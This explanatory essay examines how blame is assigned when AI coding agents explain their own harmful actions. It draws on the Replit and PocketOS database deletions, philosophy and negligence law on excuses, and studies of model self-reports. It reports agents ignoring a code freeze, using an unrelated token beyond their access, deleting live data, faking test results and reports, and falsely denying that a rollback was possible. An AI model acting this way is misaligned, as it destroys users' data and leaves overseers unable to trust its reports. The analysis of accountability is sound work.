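# How people assign blame when an AI agent excuses its own harmful action

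## Two deleted databases and what the agents said about them

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions through software tools, such as running commands. Companies use agents to write software, manage files and operate online services. Sometimes an agent does damage, such as deleting a folder it should have left alone or a company's customer records. The user then tends to ask why, and the agent generates an answer. Many of these answers describe the agent in words that people use about themselves, such as that it panicked, was confused or broke its own rules.

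What a person says about harm they caused can change how much blame they get. An AI agent, however, cannot pay for the damage it causes, and several companies are usually involved. One trained the model, another may have built the product, and a third may have deployed it. If the agent's statement reduces anyone's blame, it may reduce the blame on one of these companies. One worry is that the organisation that deployed the agent will escape blame. The best-known examples are two incidents, in July 2025 and April 2026, which support different conclusions.

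### Replit, July 2025

Replit, an American company, runs a browser-based service for building software. Customers describe the program they want in ordinary language and Replit's agent writes the code, a practice known as vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, tried the service that July and posted about it as he went. He loved it at first, and on the seventh day he reported $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan and did not mind, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). He later wrote that the agent had spent a whole day covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and had misreported the result of a unit test, a small automated check that a piece of code works.

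Lemkin had also imposed a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The order was written in one of the project's files, and SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* reports eleven separate warnings in capital letters. On 18 July he found the live database empty. It had held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

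The agent's account changed as Lemkin pressed it. Its first message, reproduced in PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool*, did not say who was responsible: "something happened between then and now that cleared the data." When Lemkin asked outright whether it had deleted the database without permission during the freeze, the agent answered "Yes" and repeated his accusation almost word for word. It then said it had seen empty query results, "panicked instead of thinking", ignored the freeze and run a destructive command. In the fullest version, in 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*, the agent called the episode a "catastrophic error in judgment", said again that it had panicked, and added that the command had looked "safe" because a database tool had reported no changes to make. When Lemkin asked for a severity score, the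 agent gave 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*.

According to the agent, the database already looked empty before the command that emptied it, but the agent does not explain how in any of the quoted messages. Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, as The Stack pointed out at the time, so the public record consists of the screenshots he chose to post.

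The agent falsely told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible because every version of the database was gone. On 19 July he tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

Lemkin blamed Replit, but the company and its agent share a name, so it is often hard to tell which he meant. "Possibly worse, it hid and lied about it," he wrote in a post that Gizmodo's *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* quotes. But he also called Replit a tool with flaws like any other, and by 19 July he was complaining about its engineering, saying that a company with that much revenue should have better guardrails. SaaStr's own account lists a design fault first among the causes. Replit used a single database for both development and the live app, so the agent could reach live data while developing the app. SaaStr then asked "Our fault?"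 and answered that it had never imagined such an arrangement. Lemkin conceded a little more in a Fortune report published on 23 July, saying that if he had known then what he knew now, he would have challenged the agent's statements about the database instead of relying on them.

In a post of 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "Unacceptable and should never be possible". NDTV reported that he promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. He announced separate databases for development and live use, easier restoration, and a mode in which customers could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Lemkin answered, "Mega improvements - love it!" Masad also said that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. He treated the deletion as a fault in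 the product, and none of his fixes concerned the agent's state of mind.

Outsiders were more critical of Lemkin. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide states that the rollback feature covers database changes, so a customer who had read it would not have believed the agent. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told TechTarget that software development "should never rely on AI guardrails alone" and that organisations should enforce the controls professional developers already use. One reader commented under the Tom's Hardware report that developers could now use AI as a scapegoat.

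### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent was working in the company's staging environment, a test copy of its system. The agent was Cursor, a widely used AI coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in a post on X the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

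The agent's login details did not match the system it was trying to use. It looked for another way in and found an API token, a string of characters that lets a program act on someone's account, in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains at Railway, the company that hosted its data, but the token gave much broader access. The agent used it to send Railway a single command deleting the storage volume that held the live database. Railway's system did not require confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups.

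The newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday customers arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reported for ABC News that Railway later recovered the data, about 30 minutes after its chief executive, Jake Cooper, connected with Crane.

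Crane had also asked the agent for its reasons. It replied, "I violated every principle I was given," and said it had guessed instead of checking, had run a destructive command that nobody requested, and had not read Railway's documentation. It also quoted one of its safety rules, which banned destructive commands unless the user explicitly requested them.

Crane made this text, which he called "the agent on the record, in writing," central to his case against the vendors. He argued roughly that Cursor advertises guardrails against destructive actions, yet the agent admitted breaking every rule it listed, and those rules matched Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own project rules. He concluded that written rules do not restrain Cursor's product and that Cursor should not sell them as protection. This argument works only if the "I" in the confession is Cursor's product, so that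 the agent's fault is a defect in what the company sells. The confession was less useful against Railway, where Crane relied on the missing confirmation step, the token's excessive permissions and the placement of the backups. He described the incident as "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure", postponed the question of the model maker's responsibility, and mentioned that he had contacted legal counsel.

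Crane used an agent's account of its own fault against two companies, which suggests that such statements don't simply shield companies from blame.

Railway accepted part of the blame. In the company's official response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab acknowledged that the deletion command had run immediately and could not be undone, while the same action on Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to reverse it. Railway then added the same delay to the command. Abdelwahab disputed Crane's claim that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. He said that narrower tokens existed, but granted that Railway's process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Cooper was blunter in a statement to ABC News, describing a "rogue customer AI" that held a token with full permissions. This description attributed the agent to the customer,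 whereas Crane's post had attributed it to Cursor. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* found no public response from Cursor or Anthropic in the week after the deletion.

Other readers drew the opposite lesson from the confession. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* doubted that anyone could expect a chatbot to assign blame accurately, and added that such a forceful confession "would certainly make me worry that the mistake was mine." Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* partly blamed the loss on a decision to give an agent access to live systems. Crane would dispute that anyone made that decision, since he says PocketOS did not know what the token could do.

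### Who held which role

Here, the developer is the company that trains the model or builds the agent product. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent into service and decides what it can access. The user is the person or firm that gives the agent its task.

| | Replit case | PocketOS case |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent | Replit's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6 |
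| Developer of the product | Replit | Anysphere, the company behind Cursor |
| Developer of the model | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Deployer | Replit | PocketOS (disputed) |
| User | Jason Lemkin and SaaStr | PocketOS |

The deployer row follows the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms. Its *SaaStr* page lists Replit as both developer and deployer, and Lemkin and his company among the harmed. Replit fits the definition of a deployer well, because it ran the agent on its own platform and had connected it to the live database. The *PocketOS* page lists PocketOS and Crane as deployers, and PocketOS also as a victim.

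That second classification is debatable. PocketOS did put Cursor to work on its systems, but "sets what it can reach" describes at least three companies here. Cursor supplied the guardrails, Railway decided what a token could do, and PocketOS left the token in a file where the agent could find it. Crane's post presents PocketOS as a customer that two vendors let down, and never as an organisation that deployed anything.

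Journalists also misidentified the company behind Cursor. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, described Cursor as "operated by Anthropic", and Leib's report attributed it to Railway. A reader of either would blame the wrong firm for the agent's conduct.

The worry that an agent's excuse could shield its deployer applies differently to the two cases. In the Replit case, the deployer was the vendor, so an excuse that shielded it would have worked against the customer. In the PocketOS case, the deployer was probably the customer, who was also a victim and published the agent's words himself.

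### Excuse, justification, confession

Rough definitions of excuse, justification and confession are enough to sort the agents' statements. An agent makes an excuse when it says that its act was wrong but that it is not fully to blame. It offers a justification when it says that the act was right, or at least permissible, in the circumstances. It confesses when it admits that it did the act and that the act was wrong, with or without an excuse.

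The clearest excuse in either case is "I panicked instead of thinking." The agent admits that it should have thought, but attributes the failure to panic, which would lessen a person's fault. Such a statement is a self-excuse, whether or not anything in the software corresponded to panic.

The remark that the command had looked safe is harder to classify. It starts as a justification, since running a harmless command might have been permissible. The agent then said "But that was completely wrong", which withdraws the justification and leaves an honest mistake, a kind of excuse. "Catastrophic error in judgment" is mostly confession with a little excuse, because an error of judgement sounds better than disobeying eleven warnings. The lines about violating the directive and destroying months of work are plain confession. The first message, which said that "something happened" to the data, fits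 none of the three groups because it doesn't mention the agent at all.

Crane's headline accurately called the PocketOS text a confession, and nearly all of it is one. The agent said that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the test system and that it had not understood the command. A human employee might well have offered both facts as excuses, but the agent listed them among its offences. It partly justified the deletion by saying it had been trying to "fix" the credential problem, but added in the same sentence that it should have asked first. It did not mention panic. Because the text excuses so little, the PocketOS case is weak evidence about the effects of self-excuses.

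Agents have continued to make both kinds of statement. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reported in July that an agent running Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one, destroyed it and said it was to blame. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, described an agent that deleted 48,000 files in September and then apologised.

Believing what an agent says can do harm even before anyone assigns blame. Lemkin believed the message about the rollback and, by SaaStr's account, nearly lost data that he could have restored with a built-in feature. Believing that the agent panicked makes the deletion look like one bad moment on its part and draws attention away from the shared database, which would have helped Replit if Masad had chosen to use that explanation. If readers accept the PocketOS confession, it hurts Cursor and helps Crane, and PocketOS's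 own handling of the token may get less attention. Who gains and who loses when people believe such statements seems to depend on which company they take the "I" to stand for.

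## What excuses and justifications do to blame

People have long excused the harm they do by saying "I panicked," and this sometimes reduces the blame they receive. Philosophers, psychologists and judges have worked out much about when and why it should, but their conclusions are about people and may or may not apply to machines.

A human version of the Replit deletion makes the theories easier to compare. During a code freeze, an engineer sees a monitoring page that shows the customer database returning no records. She thinks the data is disappearing, panics, and runs a command that she hopes will repair it, but the command wipes the live database. When her manager asks why, she says, "I panicked." In a second version, she took the live database for a test copy and says, "I did not know." In a third, a thief was copying the customers' details and deleting them was the only way to stop him,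 so she says, "I had to."

### Excuse, justification and exemption

The usual starting point is "A Plea for Excuses", a 1956 lecture by the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, which appears in his *Philosophical Papers* (1961). Someone who offers an excuse, unlike someone who offers a justification, admits that the act was bad. But she argues that it is unfair to say flatly that she did it, perhaps because somebody nudged her or because it was partly an accident. In Austin's example, someone who has dropped a tea-tray could justify it by saying that an emotional storm was about to break out, or excuse it by saying that there was a wasp.

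Few excuses clear the speaker completely. Austin pointed out that "clumsiness" and "thoughtlessness" sound more like accusations than excuses, yet clumsiness may be the best defence open to someone who has broken a dish. Similarly, an engineer who pleads panic gives a better explanation than malice, but she still has to admit that she lost control at work. Austin also found it unclear what people mean when they plead provocation. They may mean that anger took over, which is an excuse, or that the other person deserved it, which is a justification.

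The American sociologists Scott and Lyman (1968) later applied the distinction to everyday talk in *Accounts*. They defined an account as a statement that someone makes to explain untoward behaviour, and divided accounts into excuses and justifications. They described excuses as "socially approved vocabularies" for reducing responsibility (quoted in Poulson, 2017). Their four types of excuse are accident, biological drives, scapegoating and "defeasibility", which covers claims that the speaker did not know enough or did not act of her own free will. The engineer's "I did not know" and "I panicked" are both claims of defeasibility.

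The words "socially approved" matter because an excuse only works if the listener accepts it. Listeners tend to reject an excuse when the harm is too serious for it, or when their group doesn't accept that kind of reason. A passenger may forgive a driver who panicked and missed a turning, but a hospital is unlikely to accept panic as an excuse from a surgeon. Scott and Lyman's article is a classification, so it doesn't measure how much blame an accepted excuse removes.

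All of this assumes that it makes sense to blame the person, an assumption Strawson examined by looking at resentment in his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will resent it less. Pleas such as "He didn't know" and "He had to do it" work by showing that the injury did not come from ill will or indifference. You still treat him as a responsible adult, but not as fully responsible for this injury.

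"He's only a child" changes how you see the person. You stop resenting him and start thinking about how to manage, treat or train him. Strawson called this the objective attitude. You can still feel pity or even love for him, but "you cannot quarrel with him." Philosophers now call this kind of plea an exemption. Chevarie-Cossette (2024), in *The Defence-First Approach to Responsibility*, describes an exempt person, roughly, as someone whose handicap makes the act less significant.

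Panic falls between an excuse and an exemption. Strawson grouped "He wasn't himself" and "He has been under very great strain recently" with the pleas that change how we see the person, though only temporarily, and discussed them only briefly. The engineer's manager may treat her panic as an ordinary excuse and let her carry on as before. Or he may conclude that she can't control herself under pressure, so he blames her less but also trusts her less, and takes away her access to the database.

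Speakers have a reason to prefer an excuse to an exemption. According to *Excuses and Responsibility* (2008), a report of a talk by the legal philosopher John Gardner, someone who makes an excuse also claims to be able to respond to reasons. A defendant who seeks an exemption by pleading insanity gives up that claim, which can be deeply shameful.

### Why an excuse reduces blame

If the engineer admits that deleting the database was wrong, it isn't obvious why her panic should affect how much we blame her. Philosophers have several explanations, which lead to different verdicts on her.

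R. Jay Wallace argues that an excuse shows that the person broke no moral obligation. In his view, obligations govern choices, so someone who does harm by accident never made a forbidden choice. Paulina Sliwa objects that this turns excuses into justifications. Her example, in *The Power of Excuses* (2019), is a witness who gives in to police intimidation and testifies falsely, sending an innocent person to prison. The threats are serious, but less serious than years in prison, so the witness acts wrongly. Still, the pressure seems to count in his favour. Wallace can reply that the witness chose only to lie rather than face the threat, and that morality may permit that choice. But if morality permits it, the witness has nothing to excuse. Sliwa seems right, so a good theory of excuse has to allow that an excused act is still wrong.

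According to a theory that goes back to David Hume, a person has an excuse when her wrong act does not express a defect in her character. A manager who has known an engineer for years as a careful worker may well feel that he learns little about her from one bad night. But someone who betrays a secret can't excuse herself by pointing out that she is usually discreet. Gardner, in *The Gist of Excuses*, also attacks the idea that an act is excusable because it was out of character.

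Holly Smith's version of the theory avoids the problem by focusing on the motive for the particular act instead of the person's habits. On her version, an excuse shows that the motive was not reprehensible. Sliwa finds counterexamples in both directions. Someone who pours hot coffee into a colleague's lap to scald him has a nasty motive, but she may still have an excuse if he provoked her. A student who cheats to spare her parents disappointment has neither a nasty motive nor an excuse. Sliwa thinks a clean record does provide evidence, however. If the engineer is always careful, something must have gone wrong that night, and the manager should find out what before he blames her.

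Another approach is based on fairness. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) that people deserve punishment only if they had the capacity and a fair opportunity to obey the law. Kelly's *What Is an Excuse?* (2018) likewise treats excuses as reasons of fairness to limit blame for a wrong act. On this view, the engineer's excuse depends on whether she had a fair chance to stop and think.

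One objection is that this theory seems to rule out many excuses that people accept, since most people who panic could have held on with more effort. Sliwa considers an exhausted parent who shouts at her toddler at home but would have kept her temper in public. She replies that what the parent could have managed in front of other people does not show what she could manage alone and short of sleep. This is a good reply, but it doesn't help the manager much, because he can't measure how much more effort the engineer could have made.

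In Gardner's own theory, by contrast, a person has an excuse if she showed as much courage, care or self-discipline as people may properly demand of someone in her position. The demands differ by role, so a firefighter has to show more courage in a fire than a passer-by. Gardner later explained duress, the defence of someone who acts under a threat, in the same way. Such people have an excuse "because and only to the extent that they acted in reasonable fear". By this standard, the engineer has to show that her fear was reasonable and that she kept as much presence of mind as an engineer in her post should. A trainee might therefore have an excuse in a situation where a senior database administrator would not.

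Sliwa objects that tiredness, hunger and nausea can excuse people too, although nobody is justified or unjustified in feeling sick. A defender of Gardner could answer that the standard applies to how well someone copes with being tired, not to the tiredness itself. This answer works for the parent who is merely irritable, but it is less convincing for someone who has lost control altogether, because she isn't coping at all. Richard Holton and Stephen Shute, whom Sliwa quotes, say that losing self-control is not reasonable but can happen to a reasonable person.

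Sliwa's own theory rests on what a person intends when she acts. When someone does wrong, we normally infer that she lacked a morally adequate intention. An excuse blocks that inference by tracing the wrong to something else, such as a limit on her knowledge or self-control. For example, if Jones puts poison in Smith's tea with every reason to think it is sugar, he has an excuse because he meant only to sweeten the tea. The panicking engineer meant to protect the data, and on this theory she has an excuse if panic stopped that intention from guiding her actions.

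Losing control is different from giving in to temptation. Someone who meant to take only one slice of cake but takes a second has changed her mind. She no longer has the good intention, so she has no excuse. Holton and Shute suggest that a real loss of control should weaken every restraint that self-control normally maintains, including concern about getting caught. An attacker who puts on gloves before picking up the hammer still has that concern, so he hasn't lost control. By the same test, an engineer who switched off the audit log before running the command would struggle to convince people that she had panicked.

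The most awkward case for Sliwa is a parent who calmly decides to steal a wallet because someone has threatened to harm her child. The threat seems to excuse her even though she keeps her self-control. Sliwa replies that the theft was probably justified, so the parent needs no excuse. That reply works when the threatened harm is much worse than the theft, but it works less well for a witness who calmly weighs the police threats and decides to lie. His lie was unjustified, and because he kept his self-control, Sliwa has to conclude that he has no excuse either. Gardner could still excuse him if his fear was reasonable.

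Even a person with a complete excuse has obligations after causing harm. If your housemate's favourite mug slips out of your soapy hand, you have an excuse, but you still owe her an apology and perhaps a new mug. You would owe her neither if somebody else had broken it. Sliwa concludes that an excuse changes how a person is responsible but doesn't end the responsibility. So the manager can accept that the engineer panicked and still expect her to explain what happened and help restore the data.

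### How people arrive at blame

These theories concern when people ought to accept an excuse. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, describe how people actually form the judgement. In their Path Model of Blame, an observer usually goes through these steps:

1. She notices an event that breaks a norm.
2. She decides whether someone caused it. If nobody did, she may be angry or sad, but she has no one to blame.
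3. She decides whether that person brought it about intentionally.
4. If it was intentional, she considers the person's reasons. Good reasons leave little blame, and bad ones leave the most.
5. If it was unintentional, she considers whether the person should have prevented it (obligation) and could have prevented it (capacity). She blames the person only if she thinks both are true.

An observer can skip steps when the answer is obvious, as after a school shooting. The accused person can dispute any step, and the engineer's three answers dispute different ones.

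| What the engineer says | Where it enters | A likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| "I did not know" | Capacity: she could not foresee the loss | "You should have checked" |
| "I had to", because of a threat or a greater good | Reasons for an intentional act | "There was a less harmful way" |
| "I had to", because nothing else was physically possible | Capacity: she could not prevent the loss | "You could have prevented it earlier" |
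| "I panicked" | Intention, then capacity | "You could have stopped and called someone" |

Panic is the hardest case to classify. Malle and colleagues note that, in several studies, blame fell most when something altered or bypassed the normal process of choosing, such as a psychological disturbance. Panic could plausibly do that. But when a person shows that she meant no harm, observers usually go on to consider whether she should and could have prevented it, and blame can still be high.

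Malle and colleagues also differ from the philosophers in tying excuses to unintentional events. Sliwa thinks that someone who snaps and pours the coffee does so intentionally but may still have an excuse. An observer who follows the Path Model and regards the deletion as intentional will look for a good reason for it, which panic does not provide.

How far "I panicked" excuses the engineer depends largely on which act she means. She intended to run the command but not to lose the data. Austin's lecture includes an 1874 criminal case on this point, *Regina v. Finney*. Finney, an asylum attendant, turned on the hot tap while a patient was still in the bath, and the patient died of the scalding. Finney told the magistrate that he had asked the patient to get out, that a new attendant had then distracted him with a question, and that he had mistaken the tap. The jury acquitted him of manslaughter.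 Austin admired how carefully Finney separated what he did from what he intended and what he noticed, and complained that the judge and the defence lawyer had blurred these together. "I panicked" is similarly blurred, because panic might explain why the engineer ran any command during the freeze, why she chose that one, or why she ignored the warning on the screen. Her manager may be more forgiving about one of these than another.

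The evidence is stronger for some steps of the model than for others. Many experiments show that people blame intentional harm more than unintentional harm, and foreseeable harm more than unforeseeable harm. Malle and colleagues report much less evidence on obligation, since most studies use stories in which the person plainly had a duty. An exception is Hamilton's 1986 work, in which people in higher positions had stronger duties to prevent harm and got more blame when it happened. Thinking about a missed precaution can also increase blame. In a 1997 study by Creyer and Gürhan, participants blamed a driver more for a freak accident when prompted to think about seat belts. A manager who is thinking about the backup that the engineer forgot to make may react the same way. But these experiments measure moral judgements and don't show who would lose a job or pay for the damage.

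The order of the steps is also open to dispute. In *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, Spellman suggests that people may go back and forth between judging blame and judging cause, with each judgement affecting the other. If so, an already furious manager may reconsider whether the engineer really panicked. Malle and colleagues accept that emotion and motives can distort the process, and that their model makes no numerical predictions, so it can't predict how many points of blame panic should remove.

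The listener's background may also matter. Voiklis and Malle, in *Moral Cognition and its Basis in Social Cognition and Social Regulation*, describe a 1991 experiment by Howe in which circuit judges adjusted their blame twice as strongly as students did in response to mitigating information. Many psychology experiments rely on students, so these experiments may understate how much a good excuse matters to people whose job includes judging excuses.

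### Panic in negligence law

Judges have had to decide when to take panic into account. In a negligence case, a court compares what the defendant did with what a reasonably careful person would have done. Under the sudden emergency doctrine, the court asks what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same emergency, with little or no time to think.

In *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation*, a New York case from 1941, a robber jumped into a taxi and ordered the driver at gunpoint to drive. The driver braked hard and jumped out, and the moving cab mounted the pavement and hit a mother and her two children. Jumping out of a moving taxi is normally careless, but the court found that the driver was not negligent, because nobody could expect mature judgement in those seconds from a man with a gun at his back.

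The doctrine applies only if the emergency was sudden and unexpected, the defendant did not create it, and the response was reasonable for someone in that position. The defendant need not have panicked, and panic alone is not enough, so a driver who panics over a wasp may not be able to rely on the doctrine. A defendant who succeeds was not negligent, so the doctrine is closer to Gardner's standard than to a plea for leniency after a careless act.

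New York's highest court refused to apply the emergency doctrine in *Caristo v. Sanzone* (2001), where a driver had slid down an icy hill and hit another car. It had been snowing, raining and hailing for at least two hours, so the ice could not have come as a surprise. For a related reason, the doctrine does not protect people who create the emergency themselves. Someone who speeds towards a junction may react to the traffic there as well as anyone could, but the speeding was negligent and led to the crash. Sliwa similarly points out that people can lose their tempers through carelessness. If you lose control because you picked a fight, drank too much or skipped lunch, that may be your own fault.

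In *Bedor v. Johnson* (2013), the Colorado Supreme Court told trial judges to stop explaining the sudden emergency doctrine to juries, because it was more likely to mislead them than to help. Jurors in Colorado can still consider an emergency when they decide whether someone took reasonable care.

The engineer would struggle to meet these conditions even if she had done nothing wrong beforehand. A taxi driver with a gun at his back has only seconds to act, but if the table is already empty, no more records will be lost from it while she phones a colleague. Her case is stronger if she can see records disappearing one after another and has good reason to think the command will stop it.

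Now suppose the records seemed to vanish because she had run an unapproved script earlier that evening, in breach of the freeze. Her panic may be real, and it may still reduce her blame for the last command, but it doesn't reduce her blame for running the script. The manager can say that she would not have been in that position if she had followed the rule, and both Sliwa and the New York judges would agree with him.

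Training usually counts against her. If the company had drilled her to stop and call someone whenever the database looked wrong, she knew what to do and could have prevented the loss. Colleagues who have watched her handle several crises calmly may also find it harder to believe that she panicked. If she had no training, her excuse is stronger, and her employer looks worse for giving an unprepared person the power to delete everything.

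Her role matters for a slightly different reason. An on-call database administrator has a duty to protect the data and can expect emergencies, so people will demand more composure from her than from a new developer. A salesperson who came across the password has no duty to rescue the database and little skill for doing so. But she shouldn't have been running commands on it, and her manager would want to know why she logged in at all.

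### Who else a defence protects

If several people contributed to the loss, the difference between an excuse and a justification affects all of them. George Fletcher, an American scholar of criminal law, argued in *Rethinking Criminal Law* (1978) that a justification is universal, so other people may help with the act and nobody may lawfully resist it. An excuse is personal because it depends on one person's condition or circumstances. It doesn't protect a helper who lacks them, and the victim may fight back.

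If the engineer is justified in deleting the records because that is the only way to stop a thief who is copying the customers' details, the colleague who reads out the password for her is justified too. In the panic version, a colleague who knows the records are safe but reads out the password anyway can't use her panic as an excuse, because he is calm. Another colleague who cuts her connection to save the data does nothing wrong.

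A trainee's panic doesn't excuse her employer. If managers gave her full access to the live database and kept no backups, they need their own defence for those decisions. In principle, then, a personal excuse should leave everyone else's blame unchanged. People may not always follow this principle, especially if they hear a vivid story about one person's panic and very little about the backups.

Kent Greenawalt, another American legal scholar, doubted that the border was clear enough for criminal law to rely on. In *The Perplexing Borders of Justification and Excuse* (1984), he argued against trying to separate the two in a fully systematic way. Reasonable mistakes, for example, are hard to classify. Suppose the engineer had every reason to believe a thief was copying the data, but the copying was a scheduled backup. Many people would call her decision justified because she did what a sensible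 person would do on the evidence, but Fletcher would call it excused because no theft was taking place.

Whether the engineer's act is called justified or excused matters for a colleague who recognises the backup and helps her anyway. If her act is justified and anyone may assist a justified act, he seems to have done nothing wrong, which can't be right. Fletcher's classification avoids that result, but only by implying that an engineer who acted sensibly did wrong. Greenawalt noted that people can agree that someone should go free without agreeing on whether the act was right or merely forgivable, and a jury that returns "not guilty" doesn't have to say which. Baron, in *Excuses, Excuses*, likewise finds that it has proved difficult to agree on how justification and excuse differ. Fletcher's principle is still a useful guide in clear cases, such as that of the colleague who knows that the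 records are safe.

### When an excuse makes things worse

People contest 95% of the complaints made to them in person, at least to some degree, according to research by Dersley and Wootton that Malle and colleagues cite. Listeners know that people dispute accusations almost automatically, and they have good reason to be wary of a convenient explanation.

*Excuses and Character* (2001), by the psychologists Barry Schlenker, Beth Pontari and Andrew Christopher, reviews how excuses can help or harm the people who make them. A good excuse can protect a speaker's self-esteem and reputation by separating the failure from the kind of person she is. But people who make excuses also risk looking deceptive, self-absorbed and ineffectual. The risk is greatest when the excuse seems false or seems to benefit the speaker while harming someone else. The review concerns the speaker's character, which is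 not quite the same as blame for the harm. The engineer's manager could blame her less for the deletion and still decide that he can't rely on her.

Schlenker and four colleagues argued in an earlier paper, *The Triangle Model of Responsibility* (1994), that people hold someone responsible when a clear rule applied to the event, the rule bound that person, and the person had control over what happened. An excuse weakens one of these connections by challenging the clarity of the rule ("The freeze was unclear"), the person's duty ("It wasn't my job"), or their control ("I panicked"). Each kind of excuse can also hurt the person who makes it. For example, an engineer who says too often that she had no control will start to seem unfit to be in charge of a database.

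An excuse can also reveal bad standards. Austin observed that "I trod on it inadvertently" may excuse stepping on a snail but not a baby, even if it is true. Someone who offers that excuse for the baby shows that she thinks babies call for no more care than snails, and she ends up worse off than if she had kept quiet. The engineer runs a similar risk if she offers panic as a full excuse for losing every customer's records. She would probably do better to say that she panicked, should have called someone first, and has already started restoring the records.

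## Whether an agent's account of its own action can be true

The engineer's manager may doubt that she panicked, but he understands the claim. Panic is a familiar state, she was in a position to notice it, and she can remember at least some of the evening. When an AI agent generates the same claim, it is less clear what state would make it true, or how the agent could report that state accurately.

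### How a model answers "why did you do that?"

The language model inside an agent only generates text. Ordinary software runs any commands in that text and adds the results to the transcript, the running record of the session. To continue the transcript, the model processes the text so far, calculates how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, and picks one. It repeats this until the message or command is complete. The agent's deletion command and its later apology both come from this process.

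When a user asks why the agent deleted a database, the following happens:

1. The software adds the question to the transcript.
2. The model processes the transcript, which now ends with the question.
3. The model generates a likely reply, given that text and what it learned in training.

None of these steps requires a record of what caused the command. The reply may still be correct, because a colleague who read the transcript could often work out what went wrong, and so can a model. The model may even have an advantage over the colleague, because its reply can depend on the activations (large sets of numbers it computes as it processes text) from the point where it generated the command. These may preserve some trace of the state behind the deletion. The advantage disappears if the user asks a different model, or if the software has cut the earlier part of a long session.

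The wording of a question shapes the reply, which helps explain why the Replit agent's confession echoed Lemkin's accusation so closely. In *Do not yell at the language model*, Goedecke argues that forcing a model to admit a mistake is a bad idea, and notes that Lemkin had treated the agent harshly. Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin had told the agent to write an apology email the day before he discovered the deletion, and that he thought the email contained lies or half-truths. If that exchange was still in the transcript, it made another apology more likely.

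Models also apologise for things that never happened. The blog AI Weirdness describes new conversations in which the user began by complaining about advice ChatGPT had never given. ChatGPT apologised for recommending a giraffe as chief executive and for paying too little attention to "opposable thumbs". A complaint about planting radishes too late is more worrying because it was believable. ChatGPT said it had given generic timing better suited to crops like tomatoes. The blog gives a few hand-picked, amusing cases, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

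*Did you lie?* (2026) reports how often models confessed to four habits that nobody had trained into them, such as making up citations, when asked 40 questions about each habit. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions about each, and two Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 0% to 2.5%. Some of Llama's confessions may be partly true, since any language model occasionally makes up a citation, but the gap suggests that readiness to confess depends a good deal on the model.

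Training to please people probably makes a model's account of itself less accurate. Developers train models on human judgements of which replies are better, and people may well prefer a model that agrees with them and takes responsibility. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) warns that such a model may endorse whatever the prompt presents, so its self-description reflects the prompt instead of any stable trait. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models filled in a questionnaire about their typical behaviour. They chose "explicit admission" for how they handle their own errors in 96.4% of answers, but on everyday tasks they corrected themselves that way only 22.9% of the time. *AgentHabit* cautions that this doesn't prove a general bias towards flattering answers, because the models also reported some bad habits.

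Models seldom blame their circumstances. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models could tell which text a teenager had written. The models then learned the answer and explained their reasoning. Only 4 of 603 explanations blamed the text or the set-up. DeepSeek V4's explanations were the most self-critical, and 108 of its 114 opened by thanking the user. An agent that takes all the blame may do so out of habitual politeness, regardless of the facts.

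Part of an agent's account of its own action comes from human stories. Models learn to write mostly from human text, and people who have destroyed something under pressure often say that they panicked. *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026) documents a more extreme form of this borrowing, in which a reasoning model invented a human past for itself on about 40% of turns when users described a personal experience and invited a reply in kind. It still did so on 22% of turns under a plain assistant prompt. A model's claim that it once volunteered on a crisis line is false, whatever one thinks about machine minds. A claim to have panicked is harder to judge, because something inside the model might reasonably be called panic.

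### What a log can check

The software around the model usually logs the commands the agent runs. The model doesn't write this log, so a user can check the agent's account against it. The Replit agent's explanation had several parts, and each needs a different check.

| Part of the account | What could check it |
|---|---|
| It saw empty query results | The log of queries, their results and their times |
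| It ran a destructive command | The log of commands |
| It ignored the freeze | Whether the freeze order was in the text the model received |
| It acted "instead of thinking" | Whether the model generated any reasoning before the command |
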